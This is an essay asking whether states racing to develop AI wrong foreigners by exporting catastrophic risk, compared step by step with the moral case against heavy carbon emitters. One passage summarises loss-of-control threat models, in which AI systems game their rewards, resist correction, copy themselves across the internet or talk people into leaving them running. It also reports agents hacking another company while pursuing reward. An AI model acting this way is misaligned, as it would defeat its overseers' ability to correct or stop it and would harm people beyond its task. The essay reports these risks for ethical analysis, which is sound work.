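# Carbon emissions and AI racing: does a state wrong foreigners by exporting risk?

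## What is the comparison between AI racing and carbon emissions?

Burning coal, oil and gas is the main cause of climate change. Many of the states that burned the most fuel grew rich while doing so, and much of the damage falls on people in other countries who had no say. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued for more than thirty years about what the heavy emitters owe those people.

A similar complaint has since arisen about artificial intelligence (AI). A few states host the firms that build the most capable AI systems, and at least one of them, the United States, treats staying ahead as a national goal. Many researchers fear that future systems could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control, and such a disaster would not stay within the country where it began. A state that speeds up AI development may therefore endanger foreigners for gains that go mainly to its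 own citizens. Does it wrong those foreigners, as many people think a heavy emitter does?

A *racing state* is one that speeds up the development of advanced AI, or lets its firms do so, to stay ahead of rivals. *Exported risk* is the chance of serious harm that one state's activity creates for people outside it. An *AI catastrophe* is mass death or a lasting loss of human control caused by advanced AI, whether through accident, misuse or a system acting against its makers' intentions.

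### The argument in five steps

Writers on AI have borrowed parts of the climate debate, but few if any have set out the full comparison as an argument. The version below is a reconstruction, not any one author's argument.

1. A state wrongs foreigners if it enriches its citizens by an activity that gravely harms those foreigners without their consent, unless it has an excuse or makes amends.
2. High-emitting states do this.
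3. Racing states impose a risk of grave harm on foreigners, for gains that stay mostly at home.
4. No difference between the two cases matters morally.
5. So racing states wrong foreigners, and owe them duties like those of high emitters: to stop, to pay or to repair.

Step 1 is about harm and step 3 only about a risk of harm, so the conclusion does not follow without step 4. Someone who accepts the general principle and thinks that imposing a grave risk is as bad as doing grave harm could reach the conclusion without considering emissions. The climate case matters for readers who feel sure that high emitters wrong the people of an island flooded by rising seas but have no settled theory of why. They can start from that judgment and ask whether there is any reason not to judge AI racing the same way.

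The principle in step 1 relies on a *negative duty*, a duty not to harm, as opposed to a duty to help. A government that lets a factory poison a river flowing into the next country breaches a negative duty, while one that builds no hospitals abroad fails at most in a duty to help. Most people judge the poisoning more harshly, even if the lack of hospitals leads to as many deaths. The distinction matters because governments practise *compatriot partiality*, giving the interests of fellow citizens more weight than those of foreigners. Few people object that French taxes pay for schools in France and seldom for schools in Mali, but it is much less clear that the same partiality could excuse letting a factory poison a neighbour's river.

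Economists would call the poison an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those who choose an activity and gain from it. If a state dams a valley and floods its own villages, the harm falls on its citizens, who can vote against the government. If the dam also dries up a river across the border, that harm falls on people who have no vote there. An AI catastrophe would harm both groups, since it would kill the racing state's citizens along with everyone else. Emissions also harm both, because the heavy emitters have heatwaves too.

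A government that ignores deaths abroad will accept more risk, even if its own citizens are also in danger. Suppose a government weighs a project's benefit to its citizens against the deaths a worldwide disaster would cause, but counts only its own dead. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would count about one death in twenty-five. It would then tolerate a probability of disaster about twenty-five times as high as if it counted everyone. This calculation is crude and assumes that only Americans benefit. If foreigners also gained a great deal, the difference would shrink or vanish.

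### Why emissions harm people far away

Carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas from human activity, lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, which warms the lower atmosphere. Winds spread the gas around the globe within a year or two, and a substantial part of each tonne stays in the air for centuries. A tonne emitted in Ohio has the same effect on the climate as a tonne emitted in Shanxi.

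Poor countries suffer most from climate change for reasons that have little to do with how much they emit. Many lie in the tropics, where crops and outdoor workers are already near the limit of the heat they can tolerate. More of their people depend on rain-fed farming, and their governments have less money for sea walls or rebuilding after a storm. The Botswanan politician Bogolo Kenewendo (2024), in *Africa Needs More Ambitious Climate Financing*, reports that 3.6 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live in areas highly susceptible to climate change. She points to Tuvalu, a Pacific archipelago slowly disappearing under the sea. Australia has agreed to offer residency to Tuvaluans who have to leave.

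### Who is racing, and why foreigners might fear it

At the end of 2026 the United States fits the description of a racing state better than any other country. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump called his country the world leader in "superintelligence" and said that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation". "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, but the White House now uses it for AI more generally. Private firms do most of the AI development. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. A state can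 therefore count as racing merely because it lets its firms race.

It is less clear that China is racing, even though its best models are close behind the American ones. According to *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation focused on AI risk, they trail by about six months, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policy, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they trace the talk of a race mainly to American sources, including the technology industry. They also doubt that Washington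 has raced consistently, since it has allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) also question how real the race is.

That dispute matters less to the five steps than it may seem, because they apply even if only one state is racing. A government can rush to stay ahead of a rival that isn't racing, and its rushing still endangers people.

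Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a rival may win it, it may set off a war, and humans may lose control of machines far more intelligent than they are. War could result, for instance, from automating nuclear decisions or from fear that the other side is about to gain a decisive lead. Loss of control could stem partly from how developers train AI systems, which includes rewarding them for behaviour that stands in for what people want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a developer cannot tell from that behaviour what a system will do elsewhere. Having more resources and not being switched off also helps with almost any goal. A system much cleverer than its makers might therefore resist correction, copy itself across the internet or talk people into leaving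 it running, even if it had no malice or consciousness.

As evidence that AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward, Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026 that agents from the American firm OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it reached beyond the company that developed the agents.

Some AI developers share the worry. Dario Amodei, who heads the American firm Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). Others are sceptical, and Segal notes that superintelligence may never arrive. Many of those who give the warning do not claim to know how likely disaster is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, describes their view that nobody can discount the risk because it is unclear.

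*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases risk because to race is to put being first ahead of reducing risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at most mental work.) That is close to true by definition, and a defender of racing will reject the definition. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a government that wants to do so, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add practical objections: a race takes time and money from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder to work with the rival. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 experts, lists this kind of competition as a risk because it makes the release of unsafe systems more likely.

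*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of dangers, also uses the language of externalities. It classifies the risk from countries racing one another as "externalized", meaning that it reaches third parties outside the chain of firms and customers that make and use AI. However, the harm in that entry is war between states, not an AI system escaping control.

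### Who has already drawn on climate

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), three researchers at the ILINA Program, a Nairobi AI safety group, make the most developed use of the climate talks. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, they argue against the assumption that countries of the Global South can play only a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. Three of their four claims are technical. Countries such as India and Singapore could host the computers on which firms train advanced models, supply the workers whose ratings steer that training, or have developers who adapt openly released models into riskier ones. The fourth claim is historical and draws on the climate talks.

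Abungu and colleagues take two things from the climate talks. The first is the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*, under which all states share a duty but those that contributed more to the problem, or can do more about it, must do more. The principle is part of the United Nations climate convention, and they treat it as proof that poorer states can shape the design of a global institution. The second is India's conduct at the 2015 Paris conference. India was the world's third-largest emitter and relied on coal to bring its people out of poverty. Its prime minister told the conference that climate justice required leaving developing countries room to grow within the carbon the world could still emit. He said rich countries should make the deepest cuts, because of their historical responsibility and because they had the most room to cut. The final agreement reflected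 this position. It says developed countries should lead with absolute reduction targets for their whole economies, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

They warn that if governments in the Global South come to believe that highly capable AI is crucial for their development, those governments may press for looser international rules, much as the belief that cutting emissions would hold back growth shaped the Paris Agreement. Those governments might also relax data protection and labour law to attract AI firms. These changes would make it easier to develop or deploy dangerous systems.

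Their thesis is about influence. They treat India's appeal to justice as a story that influenced a negotiation, and whether racing states wrong bystanders is a separate question. The precedent has a weakness even as a guide to influence. India had leverage in Paris partly because it emitted so much, and most countries have no comparable leverage over AI. With their three technical claims, they try to identify a source of leverage, but the claims fit India or Singapore much better than, say, Malawi.

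Other writers have come closer to the moral side of the comparison, usually through a single idea. In a later paper on the same theme, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) observe that a few rich countries build the technology while its effects reach everyone, and they expect the worst effects where institutions are weak and armed conflict is common. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with Reed (2026) that most countries outside the United States and China are on course to bear all the risk and get almost none of the benefit. Natalie Jones (2023) uses climate change as her example in arguing that global catastrophic risks should be considered as a matter of justice. Trisha Ray wants to revive the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities for AI and climate together, though her subject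 includes AI's own carbon footprint and the uneven spread of its benefits rather than catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks to environmental law, among other fields, for a way to compensate people for AI harm that crosses borders.

China's president, Xi Jinping, has also used the language of historical wrong, warning in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". His complaint is that some countries may get too little of the technology, whereas the five-step argument concerns their getting too much of its danger. A state could improve access while increasing the danger, for example by giving powerful models away.

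### What the analogy has to show

An argument by analogy takes a fairly firm verdict about one case and applies it to a less settled one. Most differences between the cases are irrelevant. For example, it doesn't matter that carbon comes from chimneys and AI from data centres. But carbon emissions and AI racing do have to match in what makes the emissions wrong: the severity of the harm, the victims' lack of consent, and the fact that other people get the benefits.

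The comparison can fail at any step, with different consequences. If a state may harm foreigners to enrich its citizens, the principle in step 1 is false and the verdict on emissions no longer follows. If high emitters have a good excuse, for instance that almost nobody understood the harm for most of the industrial age, step 2 is doubtful and there is no verdict to apply to AI. Racing could still be wrong, but showing that would require an argument that doesn't rely on emissions. Step 3 fails if the gains from AI spread widely (most Chinese developers already let anyone download their best models for free) or if racing does not raise the danger.

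Step 4 is the easiest to challenge, because one relevant difference between AI racing and carbon emissions would defeat it. Warming is under way and scientists can measure it, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Billions of people cause emissions, while a few firms build the most advanced AI. This second difference may strengthen the charge that racing states wrong foreigners.

Carbon emissions and AI racing could also both be wrong and still call for different remedies. Critics whom Ray cites object that carbon markets let rich countries buy their way out of an ethical obligation, but money can at least build a sea wall or replace a lost harvest. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate, so a racing state would have to stop, or pay, beforehand.

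## May a state harm foreigners to enrich its own citizens?

Governments exist largely to look after their own citizens, and few people want that to change. Step 1 of the argument limits this role by holding that a state may not enrich its citizens by an activity that gravely harms foreigners without their consent. Someone who takes national loyalty seriously may doubt this limit. If a government can put its own people first when it builds schools, perhaps it can also do so when it decides how much coal to burn or how fast to let its firms develop AI.

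The philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, questions an assumption behind this doubt, that special treatment for compatriots always means better treatment. He lists cases in which a state has to treat foreigners better than its own people.

### What a state may do only to its own citizens

Goodin uses law as a rough guide to what people believe is right, looking to international law for the treatment of foreigners and domestic law for the treatment of citizens. A government may take a citizen's ship for public purposes if it pays compensation, but it may not take a foreigner's ship on the same terms. It may conscript and tax its citizens living abroad, but not foreigners living abroad. It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, but not one that flows on into another country. It may let a factory's noxious fumes damage its citizens'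 health and property, but not let the fumes drift over the border and do the same to foreigners.

A state may also set a low limit on what a manufacturer must pay the citizens it injures, but the limit does not bind injured foreigners. Goodin cites the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that capped the liability of companies running civilian nuclear reactors at $560 million (Congress has since raised the figure). He imagines that the Fermi reactor in Detroit had suffered a partial meltdown like the one at Chernobyl in 1986, and that the pollution had spread to Canada. The cap would have limited the damages due to Americans but not those due to Canadians, because under international law a state cannot use its own statutes to escape its obligations to others.

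These cases count against the common view that special ties strengthen every duty. For example, it is worse to let your brother starve than to let a stranger starve. If citizenship worked that way, a state would have a stronger duty not to poison its citizens than not to poison foreigners, but in Goodin's examples the duty to citizens is weaker.

Goodin considers two explanations. On the first, a country is a club that its members run for their mutual benefit. Members may have to pay taxes, fight or put up with a dirty factory, because they also get the roads, the protection and the jobs. Outsiders get none of these benefits, so the club may not make them carry its burdens. This explanation fits taxes and conscription well, and Goodin thinks a long enough argument might extend it to fumes and liability caps. He rejects it anyway, because states do not choose their members as such a club would.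 Many countries deny full membership to foreign workers who have contributed for years. They also include citizens with severe disabilities who may never contribute as much as they receive, and most people think this is right.

One explanation is that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and states divide up the work. A crowded beach has a lifeguard because a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way, and a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor for much the same reason. On this view, each state likewise has the job of protecting a particular population. If one state injures people in another's care, it does them a prima facie wrong (a wrong unless there is a good reason for it), and their own state should demand redress.

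Either explanation supports step 1. The second also leads Goodin to the much more radical conclusion that, in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong. On that explanation, a division of labour justifies favouring one's own only if it leaves nobody out, just as a lawyer may press a client's case as hard as possible provided that the other side has a lawyer too. But refugees often have no state to speak for them, and some states are too poor to protect their people. A reader can reject Goodin's conclusion and still agree that Canada should not have to absorb the costs of an American meltdown.

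Goodin's proviso bears on AI, though he was not writing about it. The government of Ghana can bargain over trade on behalf of Ghanaians, even from a weak position, but it can do almost nothing to protect them from an AI system that escapes control in California. Ghanaians have no effective protector against that danger, so on Goodin's account the United States could not excuse itself by saying that it was only looking after its own citizens.

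### What defenders of national loyalty accept

The slogan "compatriots take priority" comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who was reporting a common opinion. As Goodin quotes him, Shue qualified it with "at least in the case of duties to aid", so the opinion he reported does not extend that priority to the duty not to harm.

Shue took up harm directly in his 1981 article "Exporting Hazards". Castleman's *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes many reports during the 1970s of companies' subsidiaries in developing countries with toxic hazards that the companies' home countries no longer tolerated. *The evolving spheres of international justice* connects Shue's phrase with two disasters, at Bhopal in India, where gas from an American-controlled pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984, and at Chernobyl. The two differ on consent, because India's government had allowed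 the plant, whereas nobody asked the countries where Chernobyl's fallout landed. An AI catastrophe that began in one country and spread would be more like Chernobyl, although a government that invites a foreign AI firm to build data centres or run public services on its territory comes closer to India's position.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, argues that the duty to help weakens with distance but the duty not to harm does not. He imagines a child lying injured beside a country road, who will lose her leg unless someone takes her to hospital. A passer-by who ignores her deserves criticism, but the driver who hit her and leaves her there deserves much more. Nobody would think the driver less to blame if the accident happened far from his home, or if the child had a different nationality, language or religion.

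National ties can therefore add duties without removing any. *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism* (Knight, 2011) describes a position of this kind, discussed by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which taking on special responsibilities to some people changes neither the content nor the strength of what one owes to everyone else. For example, a woman who has a baby acquires a duty to feed it, but she still may not steal her neighbours' milk, at least if she can get some another way.

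The political theorist David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, is probably the best-known opponent of Goodin's account of where national duties come from. For Miller, duties between compatriots are more like duties between friends than a lifeguard's duties to swimmers. *David Miller's Nationalism* (Seven 2017) sets out the conditions under which, on Miller's theory, a relationship creates special duties: its members value it for its own sake, the duties are an essential part of it, and it is not inherently unjust. A criminal gang fails the last condition. Miller thinks that a nation meets all three, so compatriots owe one another things that they do not owe foreigners, whether or not this is an efficient way to look after everyone in the world.

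Miller and Goodin largely agree about harm, however. According to a summary of Miller's article, he requires strict impartiality about negative duties, so a state may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to secure large benefits for its citizens. He allows it to favour citizens when it gives aid or protects people from third parties. His theory is therefore a poor defence for a government that floods an island to keep its factories running.

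Seven argues that Miller is not entitled to this limit, because a theory that derives duties from existing relationships cannot also explain why human rights bind people who have no relationship. If Seven is right, a tougher nationalist could keep the national duties and drop the limit, which would defeat step 1. But if a neighbouring country's factory then poisoned the nationalist's own town, he could threaten or fight back but could not say that the neighbour had done anything wrong. Few people would accept that. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, writes that no one disputes the duty not to harm others, while duties to help are controversial.

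Another defence of partiality treats the government as a trustee. Someone who manages an orphan's money must invest it for the orphan and may not give it away, even to a good cause. By analogy, a minister who sacrificed growth for foreigners would be giving away what belonged to the citizens. But a trustee may not steal from the neighbours on the orphan's behalf, because the orphan has no such right to pass on. Citizens likewise cannot authorise their government to do to foreigners what they may not do themselves. Pogge accepts that politicians and diplomats should represent their compatriots, but he insists that this mandate does not cover imposing unfair global rules that cause millions of additional deaths from poverty.

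### Keeping the gains, winning the market, creating the danger

A state racing to build AI may keep most of the gains at home while its firms drive foreign firms out of business, and it may also expose foreigners to a disaster. Some of these effects are harder to justify than others.

Miller's theory gives a state considerable room to keep the gains for its own people, because it allows the state to give them priority in distributing benefits. Goodin would allow less, since he thinks resources should go where states need them to protect the people in their charge. Neither view implies that keeping the gains harms foreigners. If the United States developed a cure for malaria with AI and refused to share it, foreigners could complain that it had failed to help them. That complaint would be serious, but it would not fall under step 1.

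It is less clear whether harming foreigners through competition wrongs them. Suppose that American AI systems take over the work of call centres in the Philippines, and thousands of people lose their jobs while their American competitors gain. Whether this wrongs the workers seems to depend on whether the competition is fair, and philosophers disagree about what fairness requires between countries. According to the summary of Miller's article, conflicts between justice at home and fairness abroad, in trade and in environmental cooperation, are real dilemmas with no simple rule for which comes first. He might therefore regard the division of the cost of cutting emissions as one of these dilemmas, while still treating the destruction of someone's home as a violation of basic rights.

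Pogge would condemn more of this than most people. He argues that rich countries harm the world's poor by upholding unfair economic rules, such as trade barriers that, on a United Nations estimate he cites, were costing poor countries $700 billion a year in exports. Critics reply that poor people may be better off under these rules than under earlier ones or with no rules at all. Pogge rejects both comparisons. He points out that a man who beats his children less often than before is not benefiting them, and that nobody can say exactly what life without any rules would be like. He asks instead whether the rules are just, and counts imposing unjust rules as harm if they lead to much more poverty than a feasible alternative would. One can doubt this definition without doubting step 1, because the harms from emissions and AI can be recognized without a theory of just trade. A family that loses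 its house to a rising sea is worse off than it would have been without the emissions, and someone who dies in an AI catastrophe is worse off than if there had been none.

National loyalty therefore does the least to justify endangering people, if endangering them is wrong in roughly the way that harming them is. Pogge allows one possible exception, when harming foreigners is the only way to escape a comparable fate. A state that wants to be richer does not meet that condition, though one that fears what a rival would do with the technology might. That fear is a different kind of excuse from enrichment.

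A government could also say that the gains from racing are large enough for the winners to compensate every loser and still come out ahead. Economists call a change that passes this test an improvement even if nobody is compensated. Pogge asks whether the possibility of compensation is enough when the winners are vastly richer than the losers, or whether the winners may keep only what remains after they have actually paid. Step 1 makes an exception for a state that makes amends, and compensation that is never paid would not count as amends.

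### Why citizens can be made to gamble

A state can defend a national gamble to its residents in ways that would not work for foreigners. Jeff Haines, then a graduate student at Florida State University, explains the difference through consent. Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk, and they can rarely ask permission. A motorist's exhaust slightly harms other residents, who never agreed to it. Haines thinks the motorist may still presume their consent if the country regulates exhausts properly, compensates people who suffer, and gives everyone a say in the rules. A Bangladeshi harmed by the warming from the same exhaust has none of these protections, so the motorist cannot presume his consent.

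The conditions carry over easily to AI, though Haines does not discuss it. American voters can remove a government whose AI policy they consider too risky, and their representatives can hold hearings and pass laws. Most citizens would also gain something if the policy succeeds, because the profits of AI firms add to American tax revenue and pension funds. People elsewhere may get cheap or free AI services, but they cannot vote in American elections, and Congress has no duty to listen to them.

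The contrast between citizens and foreigners is weaker than it looks, because few Americans have voted on anything as specific as the acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe, and children have not voted at all. Compensation is a bigger problem, because no country could compensate its citizens for an event that killed most of them. So by Haines's own conditions, a government could not presume that even its own citizens consent to that risk. Foreigners would still have an additional grievance, because they never had a vote.

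Haines proposes that states that will not stop endangering foreigners should either build shared institutions with them or let them immigrate. His example is an Australian duty to admit Bangladeshis because of Australia's emissions. Immigration would help less with AI, because a Ghanaian who moved to California would gain a share of the profits and, in time, a vote, but would remain just as exposed to an AI catastrophe.

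A cap on an AI developer's liability would create the same asymmetry in a form close to Goodin's nuclear case, though he does not make the comparison himself. Suppose that Congress, to encourage AI firms, limited what any of them would have to pay for a single disaster to $10 billion. A faulty system then shut down power grids, doing $60 billion of damage in the United States and $40 billion in Canada. If the firm divided the $10 billion in proportion to the losses, Canadians would receive $4 billion and bear the other $36 billion themselves.

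Americans would bear more, $54 billion, but their representatives passed the law, they could repeal it, and they share in the growth it was meant to produce. The Canadians would have paid a $36 billion subsidy to another country's industry without being asked. If the rule that Goodin cites for reactors also applied to AI, the United States could not use its cap to justify leaving Canadians with that loss.

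The cap would also do harm before any disaster happened. A developer that can lose at most $10 billion has little financial reason to spend money preventing damage above that amount, so it would take more risk with Canadians as well as Americans. Even without a statutory cap, bankruptcy limits what any company can pay. So a state that lets a firm risk a catastrophe without requiring insurance or strict precautions has in effect already capped the firm's liability to everyone, including foreigners.

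### Where the principle is vulnerable

Goodin infers what is right from what the law permits, and he admits that the two match only roughly. He relies on long-standing custom more than on statutes and treaties because he thinks custom reflects the settled judgement of many people over a long time. His footnotes record exceptions. The United States has drafted foreigners who live there permanently, and an extreme emergency can justify taking a foreign ship. States have also broken the rules about harm. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to the countries where Chernobyl's fallout landed, and no court has made the big emitters pay for a lost island. A rule is weak evidence of a shared moral conviction if powerful states ignore it when it becomes expensive.

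That objection is weaker than it seems, because people often break rules they believe in. Goodin's claim about how states may treat their own citizens is harder to defend. International law has traditionally left governments alone in dealing with their own citizens, so it may permit a state to let a factory poison them simply because the matter lies outside its scope. That does not make the poisoning morally acceptable. The citizens may well have as strong a complaint as the foreigners. If so, Goodin is wrong that states owe foreigners more care than citizens in these cases, but step 1 is unaffected, since it requires only that foreigners have a complaint of their own.

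Trade is the harder problem. Almost every successful industry harms somebody abroad. A new shirt factory in Vietnam may close one in Bangladesh. Haines counts such losses among the risks that need consent, along with greenhouse gases and overfishing. If a state wronged foreigners whenever its economy made some of them worse off, no country could trade without wronging someone. Restricting the principle to grave harm does not solve the problem, because losing a job can ruin a family in a country without unemployment benefits.

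A more promising approach is to look at what the victims lose. A family has a right not to have its house flooded or its members killed, but a shirt factory has no right to keep its customers, who may buy elsewhere. On this version of step 1, the Philippine call-centre workers might deserve help, and might have a complaint about unfair trade rules, but their American competitors would not wrong them merely by outcompeting them. The principle would still cover people who drown, starve or otherwise die because of something another state permitted.

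Even that is too strict for ordinary industry, which causes some deaths abroad through such things as smoke and shipping accidents. The no-harm rule of international law allows for this by requiring states only to take care to prevent serious damage. A moral principle could similarly allow risks that countries impose on one another in roughly equal measure and to everyone's advantage. Airliners occasionally crash on people below, but most countries send their planes over others, and nearly all gain from air travel. Goodin's idea of a mutual-benefit club fits such risks quite well, even though the members are states. It does not excuse the danger that heavy emitters impose on Tuvalu, which contributes almost nothing to the warming that threatens it. It also does not obviously excuse a racing state, because a country with no advanced AI firms cannot expose that state to a comparable danger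 in return.

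## Who gains and who bears the danger?

Tuvalu is an extreme case, because it emits almost nothing and could lose everything. Most countries both emit and suffer from warming, though a few cold ones may have gained from it. Countries also differ in what they get from AI. The Netherlands builds none of the leading models, but a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines the chip industry depends on. These differences matter because Step 3 of the argument holds only if racing states keep most of the gains and send much of the danger abroad.

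### What emissions have cost other countries

China emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year, and the United States about an eighth. Since the industrial age began, however, the United States has emitted about a quarter of the total and China about 15%. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, emits about 4% of the annual total.

To estimate how one country's emissions have affected another, researchers run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without those of, say, the United States. The difference between the two runs is the warming that American emissions caused. They use larger models to estimate how much each country warmed as a result, since the Arctic warms faster than the tropics. Finally, they use the past relationship between temperature and economic growth to estimate how much richer or poorer each country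 would be without American emissions.

For the years 1990 to 2014, this method gives losses of more than $1.8 trillion from American emissions and a similar figure for Chinese emissions. It also gives gains of similar size, because growth seems to be fastest at moderate temperatures, so a little warming helps a cold country. American emissions cut income per head by 1–2% in much of South America, Africa and southern Asia, but raised it by 3–4% or more in Canada, Russia and Scandinavia. The gains are much less certain than the losses. Subtracting the gains from the losses would also be a mistake when asking who wronged whom, because a good harvest in Canada does not help a farmer in Niger.

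Newer estimates of the losses are higher and include large losses in rich countries. Stanford's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026) reports an estimate by Marshall Burke and his co-authors that American emissions since 1990 have done more than $10 trillion of damage. This is higher than their earlier estimate because they now count how a very hot year can hold back an economy for years afterwards. They put the losses at $500 billion for India, $330 billion for Brazil, $1.4 trillion for Europe and nearly $3 trillion for the United States itself.

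Heavy emitters bear some of the damage themselves. The United States has borne roughly a third of the dollar cost of its own emissions. But dollars are a poor measure of who suffers most. The American loss is more than $8,000 a head and the Indian loss about $350, largely because Americans have far more income to lose. Stanford reports that damage as a percentage of national output is much larger in poor regions. The figures also leave out most of what Tuvalu stands to lose, because they measure economic growth, give too little weight to rising seas and exclude the loss of a homeland.

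Much of the harm is still to come. Burke's team estimates that emissions from 1988 to 2015 from the oil of Saudi Aramco, the largest corporate emitter, did $3 trillion of damage by 2020. The same emissions could do $64 trillion of damage by the end of the century if they stay in the atmosphere. Many of the people who will be harmed are not yet born, while the drivers and shareholders have already benefited.

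### Where the gains from AI are going

A few countries dominate AI even more than they dominate emissions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters. China had 15%, and Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. Other estimates put the American lead over China much higher. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are in other countries, but the companies decide who may use them.

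According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, a country that adds no capacity will soon have a negligible share.

Investors favour the same places. They put $285.9 billion of private money into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web (2026). California alone received $218 billion. These figures exaggerate the gap with China because they leave out government money. China produced 30 notable models that year and America produced 50, and China's best models trailed America's best by less than three percentage points in performance.

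We can't tell who ends up better off from where the chips and investment are. A Kenyan hospital that buys a diagnostic tool from an American company gains if the tool is worth more to it than the price. Foreigners also own shares in American technology companies. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that firms that invent general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the value they create. AI depends on factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI firms also undercut one another's prices, much of the gain could go to foreigners.

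However, Forethought offers this as the optimistic case. By default, it expects American companies to develop superintelligence and make their country dominant, perhaps with 99% of the world's output. No economy has ever come close to that share, and the forecast concerns a technology that does not exist yet. The present figures support a more modest claim, that the United States owns most of the means of producing AI, while the gains from using it could still spread widely.

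### Risk without benefit

Anton Leicht's claim that most countries will get the risk without the benefit is mainly about the longer run. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he concedes that foreigners would probably do well at first, as American firms sold them better products, but he worries about their position relative to the United States. American laboratories can use their best models to build better ones and keep those models from competitors. A country that depended on American AI would then have little to bargain with, because cutting it off would hurt the United States much less than it would hurt that country. He thinks a stronger country might eventually want land, minerals or a site for a military base from a weaker one, which could hardly refuse.

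Leicht's advice is mostly for middle powers, rich and skilled countries such as Japan and South Korea that do not build frontier models (the most capable at any time). They could build data centres for American firms in return for guaranteed access to the models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) urge them to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. Leicht guesses that a joint project to build a frontier model would cost $500 billion over four years, and he does not expect it to happen. Forethought goes further, suggesting that allies that supply the United States with chips could demand the means to destroy American data centres if it withdrew their access.

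These plans depend on a state having something the United States needs. Japan has chip-making equipment, but Chad has nothing comparable. The plans also deal mainly with access to AI, which would not make anyone in Japan safer from a system that escaped control. If Japan built data centres in exchange for equal access, the Japanese would get a fairer share of the gains, but the extra computing power might speed up the race and increase the risk for everyone, including them. Forethought mentions that middle powers could press for a slowdown, though it expects the United States might refuse.

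### Lost jobs, attacks and dependence

Abungu and colleagues (2024) describe another way poorer countries may fare worse. Many countries of the Global South have grown by offering cheap labour, and foreign companies have moved telemarketing and computer services there. If AI can do the work for less, those companies may bring it home and automate it. Robots might later have the same effect on manufacturing. This prediction rests mainly on economic reasoning and forecasts, including work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, so the loss is plausible but not yet measured.

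They apply similar reasoning to war, noting that Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020. Their best evidence for the general pattern comes from an older technology, the internet. Less than 1% of people in Myanmar used it in 2011, and about 44% did by 2020. It brought them information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used online platforms to spread hate speech and inflame ethnic violence. A technology developed mostly elsewhere had reached a country with little capacity to control its effects. Still, Myanmar had severe ethnic conflict before it had the internet, so the technology explains only part of the violence.

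It is harder to say who is most at risk from cyberattacks. A poor country with few security specialists would probably recover more slowly, but the intrusion at Hugging Face hit a company in a rich country. Leicht points out that if someone released an open model only four months behind the frontier, terrorists and hostile governments would soon have the dangerous abilities of the best systems.

There is some evidence that other countries have lost independence. In June 2026 an American restriction on Fable, an Anthropic model, alarmed foreign governments that had begun to think of frontier AI as essential. Leicht thought the alarm was partly misplaced, since Americans could not use the model either. But the episode showed that a decision in Washington could determine which models were available in London or Seoul.

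Like warming, these lesser harms fall hardest on people with the least protection. A racing state would have unemployed workers too, but it could tax its AI companies to support them. The Philippines could not tax an American company's profits in California to support its call-centre workers.

### A danger that comes home

An AI catastrophe would not follow this pattern. Abungu and colleagues put it last among the six effects they discuss and allow that it could extend to human extinction. Weak institutions can make unemployment or war worse, but they would make little difference if everyone died.

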